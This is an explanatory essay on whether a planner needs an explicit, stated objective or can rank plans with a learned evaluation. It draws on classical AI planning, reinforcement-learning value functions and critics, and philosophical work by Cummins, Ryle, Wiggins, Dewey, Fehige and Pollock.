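# Planning with learned evaluations instead of explicit objectives

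## What a planner needs, and what makes an objective explicit

Planning means choosing what to do by predicting where several courses of action would lead and comparing them. Chess programs do this, and so do people working out how to get home. A planner therefore needs some way to tell better plans from worse ones. One way is an explicit objective, a statement or formula of what is wanted that the agent, or its designer, can read, reason from and revise. The other is a learned evaluation, an ability, learned from experience, to score situations and plans, or simply to feel that one is better than another, without a stated criterion. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a learned evaluation alone is enough for planning.

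It can be hard to tell whether a system has an explicit objective. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because anyone who played the rival could count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the rival program was even roughly synonymous with "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) discussed this story and asked in what sense the preference for an early queen could be in the system at all. The answer depends on how planners work, so this section explains that first.

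### The parts of a planner

A planner has a set of options (the actions it could take), predictions of where each option leads, an evaluation that rates some of those results above others, and a choice rule that uses the evaluation to select an action. The choice rule usually selects the option with the highest score, though some planners add a little randomness. When there are too many options to list, as in chess, the planner explores possible actions and their results step by step, which is called search.

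Early AI researchers mostly used a goal as the evaluation. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) describes the classical arrangement, in which a planner has a description of the current state of the world, a set of operators that can change it, and a formula that specifies which states count as success. The operators supply the options, and applying them to the starting state gives the predictions. The formula provides the evaluation, but a crude one, because every plan that reaches the goal counts as equally good. Haddawy and Hanks went through the proceedings of three planning conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers that reported planning algorithms and defined success clearly enough to classify. Of these, 55 defined success as reaching a goal.

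People seldom want things so flatly. Somebody who asks for three library books would still like two of them if the third is out on loan, but a goal formula that lists all three treats two books as complete failure. Decision theory has a more flexible device, the utility function, which gives a number to every complete course of events. Write c for one way things might go, U(c) for its utility, and P(c | plan) for its probability if the agent follows the plan. The plan's expected utility is then

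EU(plan) = Σ U(c) × P(c | plan)

where the sum runs over all the ways things might go, and the planner picks the plan with the highest total. A goal is a special case of this. Haddawy and Hanks showed that maximizing the chance of reaching a goal always agrees with maximizing expected utility only if utility has exactly two levels, a high one for success and a low one for failure.

The planner loses guidance in exchange for this flexibility. A goal formula helps the planner build a plan as well as judge it. The planner can look for an action whose effect matches part of the goal, then for an action that makes the first one possible, and keep working backwards. It can also measure how close a partial plan is to the goal. Haddawy and Hanks contrast this with an extreme case, a black box that only indicates which of two finished outcomes is preferable. Because the box gives no information about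 how to repair a bad plan, a planner with nothing else to go on has to generate two complete plans, work out every outcome of each, submit them to the box, discard the worse plan and start again.

That is a serious worry about learned evaluations, because many of them resemble black boxes. The difficulty arises because the box has no visible structure and also scores only finished outcomes. An evaluator that could score an unfinished plan would remove much of the difficulty, even if its structure remained hidden.

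### Reward, value, policy and critic

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error, has an evaluator of that kind. The definitions below follow Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*.

At each time step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and 0 at every other moment. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each available action. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that follow, the discounted return is

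r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. With γ at 0, only the very next reward counts. For tasks that always come to an end, such as games, γ can be 1, and then there is no discounting.

Nobody knows the return in advance, because it depends on chance and on what the agent does next. So the agent estimates it. The value function V gives, for each state s, the return to expect from there:

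V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | starting from s ]

E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent keeps following its policy. Reward and value often differ. A quiet chess position at move twenty has a reward of 0, like almost every other position, but its value may be close to +1 if the player nearly always wins from there. With the rewards above and no discounting, V is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

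Barto points out that an agent that knew the best value obtainable from every state could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. For each action, it would add the expected immediate reward to γ times the value of the next state, then take the action with the largest sum. It wouldn't need to look further because the value function already accounts for later rewards. Real agents have only estimates, so they often search several steps ahead and apply the estimate where the search stops. In both cases the value function can evaluate states partway through a plan, which Haddawy and Hanks's black box could not do.

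Another version of the value function scores actions directly, rather than the states they lead to. An agent that simply takes the highest-scoring action may behave very well, but it isn't planning in the sense used here, because it doesn't predict where its actions lead.

A critic is a learned evaluator that scores an agent's actions or unfinished plans, in training or while the agent plans. The term comes from a design in which an actor picks actions using a policy, and a critic scores each action after it is taken, using estimated values of states. Suppose the critic estimates the current state's value at 0.5, the actor moves, no reward arrives, and the critic estimates the new state's value at 0.6. With no discounting, the move has raised the estimated value by 0.1, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it in that state. The critic also shifts its estimate for the earlier state a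 fraction of the way towards 0.6. If that fraction is one tenth, 0.5 becomes 0.51. Barto and two colleagues used this design in 1983 to balance a simulated pole on a cart. The critic let the actor learn from a score for each action immediately, although the aim was long-run reward.

A system can contain both a learned evaluation and an explicit objective. In the chess case, a person specified that a win is worth +1 and the agent learned everything else, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. In other systems, even the reward is learned. It comes from a reward model, a network that engineers train on people's judgements to score finished outputs or behaviour. The phrase "learned evaluation" covers both kinds of system, and whether a system has a stated objective depends on which part of it one examines.

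### One trip, two planners

For example, a driver can get to the airport by route A, which takes 30 minutes and costs $4 in tolls, or by route B, which takes 35 minutes and has no tolls.

The formula planner scores each route by a rule its designer wrote, which subtracts 1 point per minute and 2 points per dollar of toll. Route A scores −30 − 8 = −38 and Route B scores −35, so the planner chooses B.

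The ratings planner has no such rule. Its designer trained a network only on the driver's ratings of past trips, and the network scores any new route between 0 and 1. It gives route A 0.42 and route B 0.58, so this planner also takes B.

The two planners have the same options, predictions and choice rule, and they do the same thing on this trip, so a passenger couldn't tell them apart. They differ in what anyone can do with the evaluation besides run it. The formula contains an exchange rate of two minutes to the dollar, so the driver can work out that route A would win if the toll fell below $2.50. A driver in more of a hurry, who would pay a dollar to save one minute, can see that the 2 should be changed to a 1, which gives route A a score of −34 and puts it ahead of route B's −35.

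The ratings planner has no explicit exchange rate between time and money. To find the toll at which it would switch routes, someone would have to rescore route A with tolls of $3.50, $3, $2.50 and so on until the ranking changed. The answer might hold only for this trip, since a network can trade time against money at different rates at midnight and in the rush hour. The driver may care more about five minutes in the rush hour, in which case the network reflects a preference that the formula omits.

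The formula isn't right just because it is explicit, either. Suppose route B has an unreliable junction, so that it takes 31 minutes four days out of five and 51 minutes on the fifth. The average is still 35 minutes, so the expected score is still −35 and the formula planner still takes B. A planner that maximizes the chance of arriving within 40 minutes takes A instead, because A always succeeds and B succeeds only four times in five. Its objective is just as explicit as the formula.

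### Information that nobody wrote down

Cummins first set aside an uninteresting explanation of the queen example, which is that the program might contain a general rule for setting the goal of bringing out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances tend to arise early, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the program will regularly construct the goal of deploying the queen while it runs. That goal is explicit, even though nobody wrote it into the code. Cummins's criterion is which representations the system builds or stores at run time, and reading the source code may not be enough to identify them.

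In the interesting cases, the system never forms such a goal. Information can still be present in several ways, all of which Cummins calls inexplicit information.

Information can be implicit in a program's flow of control, the order in which it does things. Cummins's example is a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it is checking capacitors, the power supply must be working, though no symbol in memory records that fact. A chess program could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. A badly designed program might consider moves by its lowest-rated pieces first and go on to higher-rated ones only when it finds no acceptable move. Suppose its test of acceptability gives a lot of weight to aggression, which suits the middle of the game. Few moves are aggressive in the opening, so moves by the lower-rated pieces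 keep failing the test and the program keeps reaching the queen.

A route planner could work this way too. It would check toll-free routes first, accept the first one that takes less than 40 minutes, and consider toll roads only if none passes. With the original figures, it chooses route B without ever scoring route A. Nothing in the planner compares money with time, and its preference for free roads is encoded only in the order of the checks.

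Information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins imagines directions to a house that use only left and right turns, a count of intersections, and a parked car as a landmark. They lead to the right house if followed in the right town, but nobody could deduce the address from them. A reader could not even tell whether two such sets of directions end at the same house without following them or tracing them on a detailed map. If the neighbour moves the car, the visitor may end up at the bus depot. Cummins's chess example is a program with mediocre tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit those tactics in similar ways, and the program can then protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment would then be the opponent's goal.

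The ratings planner is much like the directions. Someone has to run the network to learn where it leads, and it may depend on surroundings that nobody listed. If the driver dislikes toll roads because the local ones are noisy, low scores for toll roads carry information about noise only as long as toll roads tend to be noisy.

The last kind is information in rules that the system executes without representing them. Cummins imagines a program called FIXIT that diagnoses broken appliances. It might have a rule to check whether an appliance is plugged in if it doesn't start. An expert repairer acts on this rule directly. A novice has to work out from the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start that the plug is worth checking, and so is slower and makes different sorts of mistakes. FIXIT could store the rule in memory and look it up, or the rule could be just one of the instructions that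 make up the program. In the second case, the program executes the rule without representing it.

### When is an objective explicit?

Cummins argues against Dennett's chess designer that even a program containing the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" does not believe that it should get its queen out early. In Cummins's view, the programmer believed this and the program merely executes the instruction. A rubber band "follows" the rule that it should stretch when pulled without believing anything about stretching, so executing a rule is not the same as believing it.

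The chess program has other things that resemble beliefs. It keeps a record of where the pieces stand, uses that record to work out its moves, and updates it when the opponent moves. The program doesn't use the instruction about the queen in this way. The instruction is written in a file on the computer's disk, but that doesn't make it resemble a belief of the chess program, because only the interpreter, the separate software that runs the program, reads the file.

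This contrast gives a test for explicit belief. A system has an explicit belief only if it represents the content, can use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and can assess it against evidence. Cummins offers these as the main necessary conditions, not a full definition of belief, but they are enough to sort cases.

The test needs adjusting before it can apply to objectives, which are closer to desires than to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a familiar distinction between the two: a person who believes something false has made a mistake, while a person who wants something that isn't so has not, or not in the same way. No fact about traffic could refute "a dollar is worth two minutes". But if the driver regularly pays $4 to save three minutes, that could count against it as a description of what the driver wants. So an objective is open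 to evidence if the agent or its designer can revise it for a reason.

A taxi firm might have a written rule that its drivers avoid tolls unless the passenger would otherwise be late. A driver can remember the rule, reason from it ("this passenger will miss the flight, so the toll road is allowed") and show the firm evidence that the rule is losing it customers. The rule therefore meets every criterion for being explicit to the driver. If an engineer builds the same rule, word for word, into a navigation device as an instruction, it is still explicit to the engineer but not to the device, which only executes it.

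A hand-written scoring formula is therefore explicit to its designer, while the planner only executes it. The formula planner multiplies tolls by 2, but it infers nothing from that number and can't check whether it is right. A designer could build a planner that does both, for example by having it store the exchange rate, compare it with the driver's choices and propose a new figure, but most planners with scoring formulas have no such mechanism. People who say that classical planners have explicit objectives often mean that the objectives are explicit to the engineers.

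A value network's verdict on a position meets the tests for explicitness fairly well, but the grounds for that verdict do badly. When the network assigns 0.58 to a chess position, that number is a representation that exists while the system runs. The search compares it with other numbers and passes it along, which is at least a weak form of using it as a premise. If the network is still learning, the results of later games will correct it. But whatever makes the network favour open files or safe kings is spread over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The network executes these just as the rubber band stretches. Training changes the weights in response to evidence, but no stated criterion is ever assessed and then accepted or rejected.

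Someone who looks over a travel plan and feels uneasy is in a similar position. They notice the feeling and can reason from it ("something about this bothers me, so I won't book yet"), and new information can dispel it, but they may not know what about the plan bothers them. Unlike the value network, the traveller can ask themselves what the trouble is, and sometimes they find an answer, such as a forty-minute connection. That answer gives them a premise they can dispute, where before they had only the feeling.

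One objection comes from Spitzer (2016), who holds in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* that what a system merely executes can still be a representation. Spitzer starts from a later distinction of Dennett's between explicit representations, which a system stores and uses; implicit ones, which follow logically from the explicit ones; and tacit ones, which are built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator gets from 2 + 2 to 4 without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Its circuits represent arithmetic tacitly. (If it used a lookup table, the entries would be explicit.) To defend the word "represent" here, Spitzer borrows two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A representation has to carry information about something, and it has to have the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers designed them for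 that purpose.

The argument is reasonable, and it would also apply to a value network, since training gives the weights their function much as design gives the circuits theirs. But it addresses only the first of Cummins's conditions. Spitzer agrees that the calculator does not consult its circuitry, and that a system does not use tacit representations the way it uses explicit ones. So even if the ratings planner's weights do represent the driver's tastes, the planner cannot use those tastes as a premise. Spitzer and Cummins disagree about what counts as representation, but their disagreement does not change the distinction between stated and unstated objectives.

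The other objection rejects Cummins's approach to belief altogether. Many philosophers think that believing something means having the right internal representation. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, look to patterns of behaviour. If an alien of unknown make-up settled in the United States and became a competent tax lawyer, it would seem natural to say that the alien believes tax returns are due in April, whatever is inside its head. Dennett's own view is of this second kind. He holds that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or its design but falls into a pattern once an observer credits it with beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess machine would then have beliefs, in which case the designer's remark about the queen may have been literally true.

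An observer may be right to attribute a belief to a system because of how it behaves, but that doesn't give the system an explicit objective. The attribution is the observer's statement, and the system cannot reason from it. Behaviour also tends to fit too many attributions, and Dennett concedes that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes do equally well. On the airport trip, a planner would choose B over A if it counted a dollar as two minutes, three minutes, or anything above one and a quarter. It would also choose B if it refused tolls on principle. More trips would rule out some of these interpretations, and with enough of them an observer might arrive at a very good description, but someone would still have to write it down before anyone could argue with it.

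### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement "a planner needs an objective" can mean at least three things:

1. A planner needs something that ranks plans.
2. A planner needs a distinct component that ranks them.
3. A planner needs a statement of what it values.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and an argument for the first is not yet an argument for the third.

The claim that a planner must rank plans is close to true by definition. If an agent predicted where ten plans lead and then picked one at random, its predictions would have no effect on its choice. The ranking can be very coarse, since a classical goal sorts plans into only two groups, those that succeed and those that don't. It can also be implicit in the order of the search, as in the planner that checks toll-free roads first.

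The planner that searches toll-free roads first is also a problem for the component claim. Here, an evaluator counts as distinct if an engineer could replace it without changing the options, the predictions or the choice rule. The formula planner has a distinct evaluator, because an engineer could replace the formula with the ratings network and leave everything else as it is. The toll-free planner has no such part, so to make it prefer quick roads to free ones, the engineer would have to rebuild its search order.

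Even where there is something to swap, the ranking need not sit in one particular place. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, studied planners that can look only a limited number of steps ahead. The common remedy is to add a score L for the state where the lookahead stops, to stand in for everything beyond it. Sorg and colleagues proved that a designer can get the same effect by leaving out that final score and changing the reward at each step instead. The trick is to add γ times L for the state the agent enters and subtract L for the state it leaves. Over two steps, from state s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the total becomes

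r₁ + γL(s₁) − L(s₀) + γ[ r₂ + γL(s₂) − L(s₁) ] = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²L(s₂) − L(s₀)

The terms for the middle state cancel, leaving the ordinary return plus the discounted score for the final state, minus L(s₀). Since L(s₀) is the same for every plan that starts from s₀, it cannot change their order. In the planning algorithms that the paper examines, the two designs behave identically, although only one has a separate evaluator at the end of its lookahead.

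The equivalence holds in only one direction. Suppose that two trips to the airport, one by the coast road and one by the motorway, earn the same under the original reward. A score that depends only on the final state must rate them equally, because both end at the airport, but a score spread over the steps can rate the coast road higher. Sorg and colleagues found that spreading the score over the steps brings no extra benefit when a planner's only weakness is that it cannot look far enough ahead, but does help planners that also approximate the earlier part of the search, for instance by sampling a few possible results of each action instead of considering all of them. The ranking's position therefore affects how well a limited planner performs, but no single position is required.

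The same paper distinguishes the reward that expresses what the designer wants from the reward that the designer gives the agent to plan with, which discussions of objectives often merge. For an agent with limited foresight or computing power, the best reward to plan with may differ from the one the designer cares about. An explicit formula inside a planner can therefore be easy to read and still describe something that nobody wants for its own sake.

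The statement claim is the contested one. The ratings planner looks like a counterexample, since it has options, predictions, a choice rule and a working evaluation, but no statement about time or money. A defender of the claim can reply that its designer did state an objective, namely that the network's scores should match the driver's ratings. That is true, and it satisfies a weak reading of the claim, on which somebody has to state something at some point. But the designer would have given the same instruction for a driver who loved toll roads, because it specifies how the network should learn, not what makes one route better than another. If the claim is that a planner, or someone responsible for it, must be able to state what makes one route better, then the ratings planner is a counterexample, since it can plan a route to the airport without meeting that requirement.

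## Arguments that planning requires stated ends, and the replies

People who think that planning requires stated ends have an answer to the example of the ratings planner. They can reply that the network causes the planner to pick route B but doesn't guide it, much as a slope causes a ball to roll left. On this view, real planning means acting on a standard, and nobody can act on a standard they have never put into words. The full argument goes like this:

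1. To plan is to compare courses of action.
2. Comparing them takes a standard, something that makes one course better than another.
3. A standard guides an agent only if the agent has stated it, at least to itself.
4. So an agent that plans has stated what it values.

"Stated" here means explicit to the agent by Cummins's test, so nothing has to be said aloud. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The obvious premise to reject is that a standard must be stated, but the premises about comparison also need some revision.

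### What planners compare

People don't always compare plans. Someone looking for dinner near a theatre may take the first restaurant that is open and not too expensive. Philosophers call this satisficing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* notes that perfectly rational people often seem content with what is good enough, even when they know that something better is available. Satisficing still involves a standard, as comparing plans does, because the diner checks each restaurant against a threshold.

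A more serious difficulty is that even when a planner's standard is completely explicit, it's often unclear which plans to compare. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, imagines an office robot that has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. Suppose that delivering to office 1 is worth 8 and delivering to office 2 is worth 6, because office 2 is further away. Suppose also that the robot could recharge its battery afterwards, which is worth another 5. The plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge" is worth 11, so it beats "deliver to office 1", but it loses to "deliver to office 1, then recharge", which is worth 13. Pollock argues that a planner can nearly always reverse a comparison like this by adding some useful but unrelated step to the losing plan. He concludes that a rational agent in the real world can't simply adopt whichever plan has no better competitor, because there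 is almost always a better competitor.

The premise that comparing plans requires a standard holds if "standard" covers anything that sorts plans into better and worse, including a feeling. If the defender means something narrower, such as a rule, the premise assumes most of the conclusion.

### Why a standard might have to be stated

Suppose two people always sit near the exit in a cinema. One is a fire officer who thinks about getting out. The other sits there out of habit and has never thought about it. Both conform to the rule "sit near the exit", but only the officer seems to act on it. A natural explanation is that recognizing safety as a reason moves the officer to sit there.

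McAninch calls this the guidance condition and finds it in the work of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. According to the condition, a consideration guides a person only if they recognize it as a reason and that recognition motivates them. Korsgaard worries that without the recognition, the person isn't actively involved in the action, and any rationality in the action isn't theirs. This worry is reasonable and is the best motive for thinking that standards have to be stated. If an evaluation influences me without my knowing what it is, it's hard to see why I should get any credit for the plan.

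### The regress

Problems arise when someone tries to use a stated standard. Suppose a woman is choosing between dinner with a friend and a film with colleagues, and she has told herself that a good evening means good conversation.

1. To apply this, she has to judge which plan would have good conversation in it. The colleagues may go for a drink after the film, and the friend may want to talk about money all night.
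2. That judgement is an evaluation. She can make it well or badly, and it puts one plan ahead of the other.
3. If a standard guides an agent only when stated, she needs another statement to guide this judgement, perhaps that good conversation is relaxed and about something both people care about.
4. Now she has to judge which evening would be relaxed, and that takes a further statement.
5. The series has no end. Either she never chooses, or at some point she evaluates without a stated standard.

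She does choose, so some evaluations guide people without being stated. As worded, the premise is false.

Gilbert Ryle used a version of this argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering the right rules and then following them. People can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly, since they can think of the wrong rule, or of the right rule at the wrong moment. If all intelligent action needed prior consideration, the considering would need it too. This applies in particular to deliberation, which *Practical Deliberation Is Normative* defines as a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind. Because deliberation is itself an activity, it can't be what makes every intelligent activity intelligent.

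Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it won't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise grants this, adds it to the list of premises, and asks why it should accept the conclusion now. Achilles then needs another premise, and another after that. However long the list gets, the tortoise still has to draw the conclusion itself. A planner with a long list of stated values is in the same position, because the list doesn't rank any plans until the planner uses it to compare them.

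Peter Railton applied the regress argument to action in "How to Engage Reason" (2004). If a consideration could move people only after they had reflected on it and endorsed it, the endorsement would also have to move them, and so would need its own endorsement.

Korsgaard replies that some principles are constitutive of acting, so anyone who wills anything is already committed to them. The agent doesn't need a further reason to follow these principles, so the regress stops there. McAninch argues that this reply fails. Even if it succeeds, it does little to support the view that standards must be stated, because the regress stops at principles the agent follows without first having recognized them.

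One can also hold that reasons guide people without requiring that people recognize them as reasons. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* suggests that a person may respond to the justifying force of a reason without judging that it is a reason. For example, a host might turn the music down when a guest leans in to hear. The host may never have thought of the guest's leaning as a reason for anything, but would have left the music alone if the guest had been leaning towards the snacks. This seems to me roughly the right account of what separates guidance from mere causation, though it has drawbacks.

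The paper argues that it works only with a reductive account of reasons, one that explains what a reason is in other terms, and such accounts are controversial.

### What the regress leaves standing

A defender of stated ends can accept the regress argument and lose very little. It shows that people apply rules without further rules, but not that they can do without the rule they started from. Perhaps every planner needs one stated standard, such as "get there in the fewest minutes", and applies it by unstated skill. The defender can then revise the premise to say that a plan needs at least one stated standard, which the regress argument doesn't refute.

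Whether the rewritten premise is any good depends on how far the stated end determines the ranking of plans. "Fewest minutes" determines it almost entirely. Two people who disagree about everything else could time the same two routes with a stopwatch and rank them the same way. Replacing the phrase with "fewest dollars" would change the ranking.

The stated end "a good evening" hardly helps to rank the options. Two people could both adopt it and rank the same five evenings in opposite orders without either misapplying it. If each were told instead to pick whichever evening seemed best, their rankings would probably stay the same. The end does rule out choosing an evening purely because it would help one's career, but it doesn't rank dinner above the film. So the rewritten premise, that planning requires a stated standard, is either false of plans like these or true only because "do something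 good" counts as a stated standard, in which case we learn almost nothing from it about what planners need.

### Working out the end while deliberating

Many of the ends people care about most are vague, like the good evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of wanting to succeed in a career and to be loyal to one's friends without being clear about exactly what these require. A person has to specify such ends before it makes sense to ask what would bring them about. Several philosophers, including Aurel Kolnai in *Deliberation Is of Ends*, have concluded that deliberation settles ends as well as means.

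Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reached a similar view through Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward the end". Wiggins distinguished two things this could mean. A cloak is a means to keeping warm, because it causes a result that someone could describe without mentioning cloaks. Other things are constituents of an end, so that having them is already part of achieving it, as a long talk over dinner is part of a good evening. Finding the constituents isn't a causal question, and people have to do it before the end is clear, because that is how the end becomes clear. Wiggins thought that this takes what he called situational appreciation, an ability, which no rule supplies, to see which features of the circumstances matter to the decision at hand.

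Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as an alternative both to applying a rule deductively and to reasoning from ends to means. People can specify their ends and norms once they stop reading them as absolute, that is, as covering every possible act without exception. Someone who starts from "keep promises" may meet a promise extracted by threats and settle on "keep promises freely made". The new norm is a more exact version of what the person was already committed to, but it is neither a logical consequence of the original norm nor a means to it. *Ends in deliberation*, another chapter of the same book, describes ends as items that may simply frame a problem for the deliberator or may also come up for deliberation themselves. For example, someone may start planning with "a good evening" as the end and later reconsider that end.

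In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey described this deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal, in imagination, of competing lines of action. It begins when a person can no longer act from habit alone, for instance because two habits conflict. The person imagines one course and where it seems to lead, finds the result attractive or repellent, and then tries another. Because an imagined act, unlike a real one, can be taken back, the person learns something about each course without having to live with it. The person makes a choice when one imagined course reconciles the conflicting tendencies well enough for action to resume.

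Dewey contrasted this rehearsal with adding up future pleasures and pains, which nobody has access to in advance. On his account, people evaluate what they imagine by their present response to it. This is planning in the sense used here, and it doesn't require people to state beforehand what they want. If they do state it, they may do so near the end, as a report of how the rehearsal went ("what I really want is to stay in"). The weak point is that the response may be a poor guide, since people sometimes enjoy imagining a thing much more than the thing itself.

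### The instrumentalist reply

Instrumentalists hold that reason can criticize the choice of means but not the ends themselves. They don't see vague ends as much of an objection to this view. They can reply that a vague end is still an end, and that working out what would satisfy it is ordinary fact-finding about oneself. On this view, a diner who studies a menu and settles on the soup has discovered what they felt like eating rather than created a new desire.

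Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives a careful version of this idea, on which a person desires a state of affairs if fully and vividly imagining it would please them. He adds refinements to deal with drugs, bad moods and similar interference, and suggests asking whether the person would be happier imagining the thing than imagining its opposite. On this definition, a plumber busy with a dripping tap still cares about his children, because imagining them happy would please him.

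Fehige applies this to a story of Richardson's. A politician plans to impress voters by helping the homeless. As he thinks it over, he sees how appalling their condition is and becomes disgusted at the idea of using them for a campaign. He ends up wanting to help whether or not he gets elected. Richardson holds that deliberation has given the politician a new final end, while Fehige holds that he has found out what his ends were. Fehige asks in what sense a desire was ever for a thing if merely grasping what that thing is could make the desire vanish.

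This question assumes that there was a settled answer to find, and there may not have been. The politician might have ended up caring about the homeless if he had imagined the shelter first, and about the election if he had imagined election night first. Neither order looks like the kind of interference Fehige excludes, and there would be no single end for the politician to detect by imagining. How often people are like this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the decision.

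The question of stated ends hardly depends on who is right, though. Fehige's ends are dispositions to feel pleased or displeased, which a person can have for years without knowing it and can struggle to identify. If he is right, the politician had an end all along but had never stated it. On the instrumentalist reply, then, planning still starts from ends, but those ends need not be stated.

### How likings could evaluate plans

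Fehige doesn't explain how feelings about particular things combine into a choice between plans. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock proposes a mechanism, which he intends both as an account of people and as a design for artificial agents.

Pollock's account begins with situation-liking, which is how much a person likes their situation at a given moment. It's a general feeling, like being cheerful, and doesn't have to be about anything. Hunger, pain and tiredness affect it independently of beliefs. As a child learns about the world, conditioning lets beliefs affect it as well. From this experience, people form feature-likings, which are likings for kinds of situation, such as eating Greek food. A feature-liking works like a forecast of how much that kind of situation will raise or lower situation-liking, added up over the time the effect lasts.

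Forecasts can be wrong. Pollock describes a woman who has always wanted to travel and spends years doing it. She sincerely tells people that she likes it, but she never enjoys a trip. Her unstated reaction to each trip is better evidence of what she should plan than her statement is. Situation-liking isn't infallible either. Someone who wrongly believes they have made a great discovery will be delighted with their situation, so Pollock uses the feeling they would have if they knew the relevant facts.

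A person evaluates a plan by imagining how it might turn out and picking out the features of each outcome that they expect to affect how they feel. The value of an outcome is the sum of the values of those features, and the value of the plan is roughly its expected utility.

Adding the values of the features is only a default. Suppose eating vanilla ice cream is worth 5 to someone and eating a dill pickle is worth −1. If a friend offers the ice cream on condition that they eat the pickle first, the sum is 4. But ice cream is less pleasant right after a pickle, so the person's memory may hold a separate value for the pair, say −2, which overrides the sum. The plan would then be a bad one even though it achieves its goal.

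Nobody does this arithmetic when choosing from a menu. Pollock thinks people represent values the way they represent lengths by eye. Most people can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either. They can also draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of the areas of three irregular shapes, though calculating it would be extremely laborious. In the same way, a person imagines how an evening might go, notices how much they like the idea, does this for a few other possibilities, and, in Pollock's phrase, mushes them all together, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

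Pollock adds a regress argument. A ruler is useful only if it keeps its length when moved. Checking it against a second ruler raises the same question about the second, so measuring with rulers depends on an earlier ability to judge lengths without them. Numerical measures of value would likewise depend on an ability to evaluate without numbers. Rulers are still far more precise than the eye, and Pollock thinks numbers might improve evaluation too if someone could work out how to get them.

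Pollock supports his account with introspection and arguments about what a mind could feasibly compute, but he reports no experiments on how people plan. He provides a worked-out design in which felt, learned evaluations rank plans. The design also gives some support to the view that planning requires stated ends. To avoid the endless generating and scoring that a planner would need with Haddawy and Hanks's black box, Pollock's agent adopts goals, such as having some ice cream, and looks for plans that would achieve them. These goals are representations that the agent can reason from. So a planner may well need explicit goals to find plans worth considering, even if it judges those plans by something else. This claim is narrower than the one that opened this section, because a goal like "have some ice cream" is temporary, and the agent drops it when the plan turns out to involve a pickle.

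### Utility functions that describe a chooser

Decision theory seems to offer another way back to stated values. If a person's choices are consistent enough, there is a utility function that fits them, and it's tempting to conclude that the person must have had the function all along. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known result of this kind. It concerns gambles, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. Write L ≽ M for "the person likes L at least as much as M", and pL + (1 − p)N for a gamble that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. In a standard modern form, the axioms are:

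- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
- **Transitivity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity:** if the person prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p between 0 and 1 at which they are indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- **Independence:** L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides doesn't change the order.

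If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M.

The numbers come from the choices. Suppose someone likes a concert best, dinner at home next, and being stuck at a station least. We can set u(concert) = 1 and u(station) = 0. If they are indifferent between dinner for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the concert and a 30 percent chance of the station, then u(dinner) = 0.7. An observer can now predict other choices. An even chance of the concert or dinner has an expected utility of 0.85, and an 80 percent chance of the concert with a 20 percent chance of the station has an expected utility of 0.8, so this person will prefer the first.

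None of this requires 0.7 to exist anywhere in the person. A machine could make the same choices among twenty gambles by looking up each pair in a table of 190 entries, each naming the gamble the person chose. The function u would describe this machine equally well, but the machine contains no utilities and never calculates an expected value. The numbers aren't unique either. Multiplying them all by 10 and adding 3 gives 13 for the concert, 10 for dinner and 3 for the station, which predict exactly the same choices. The result establishes that a measure exists but shows nothing directly about how people make decisions, as Pollock remarks of similar theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage.

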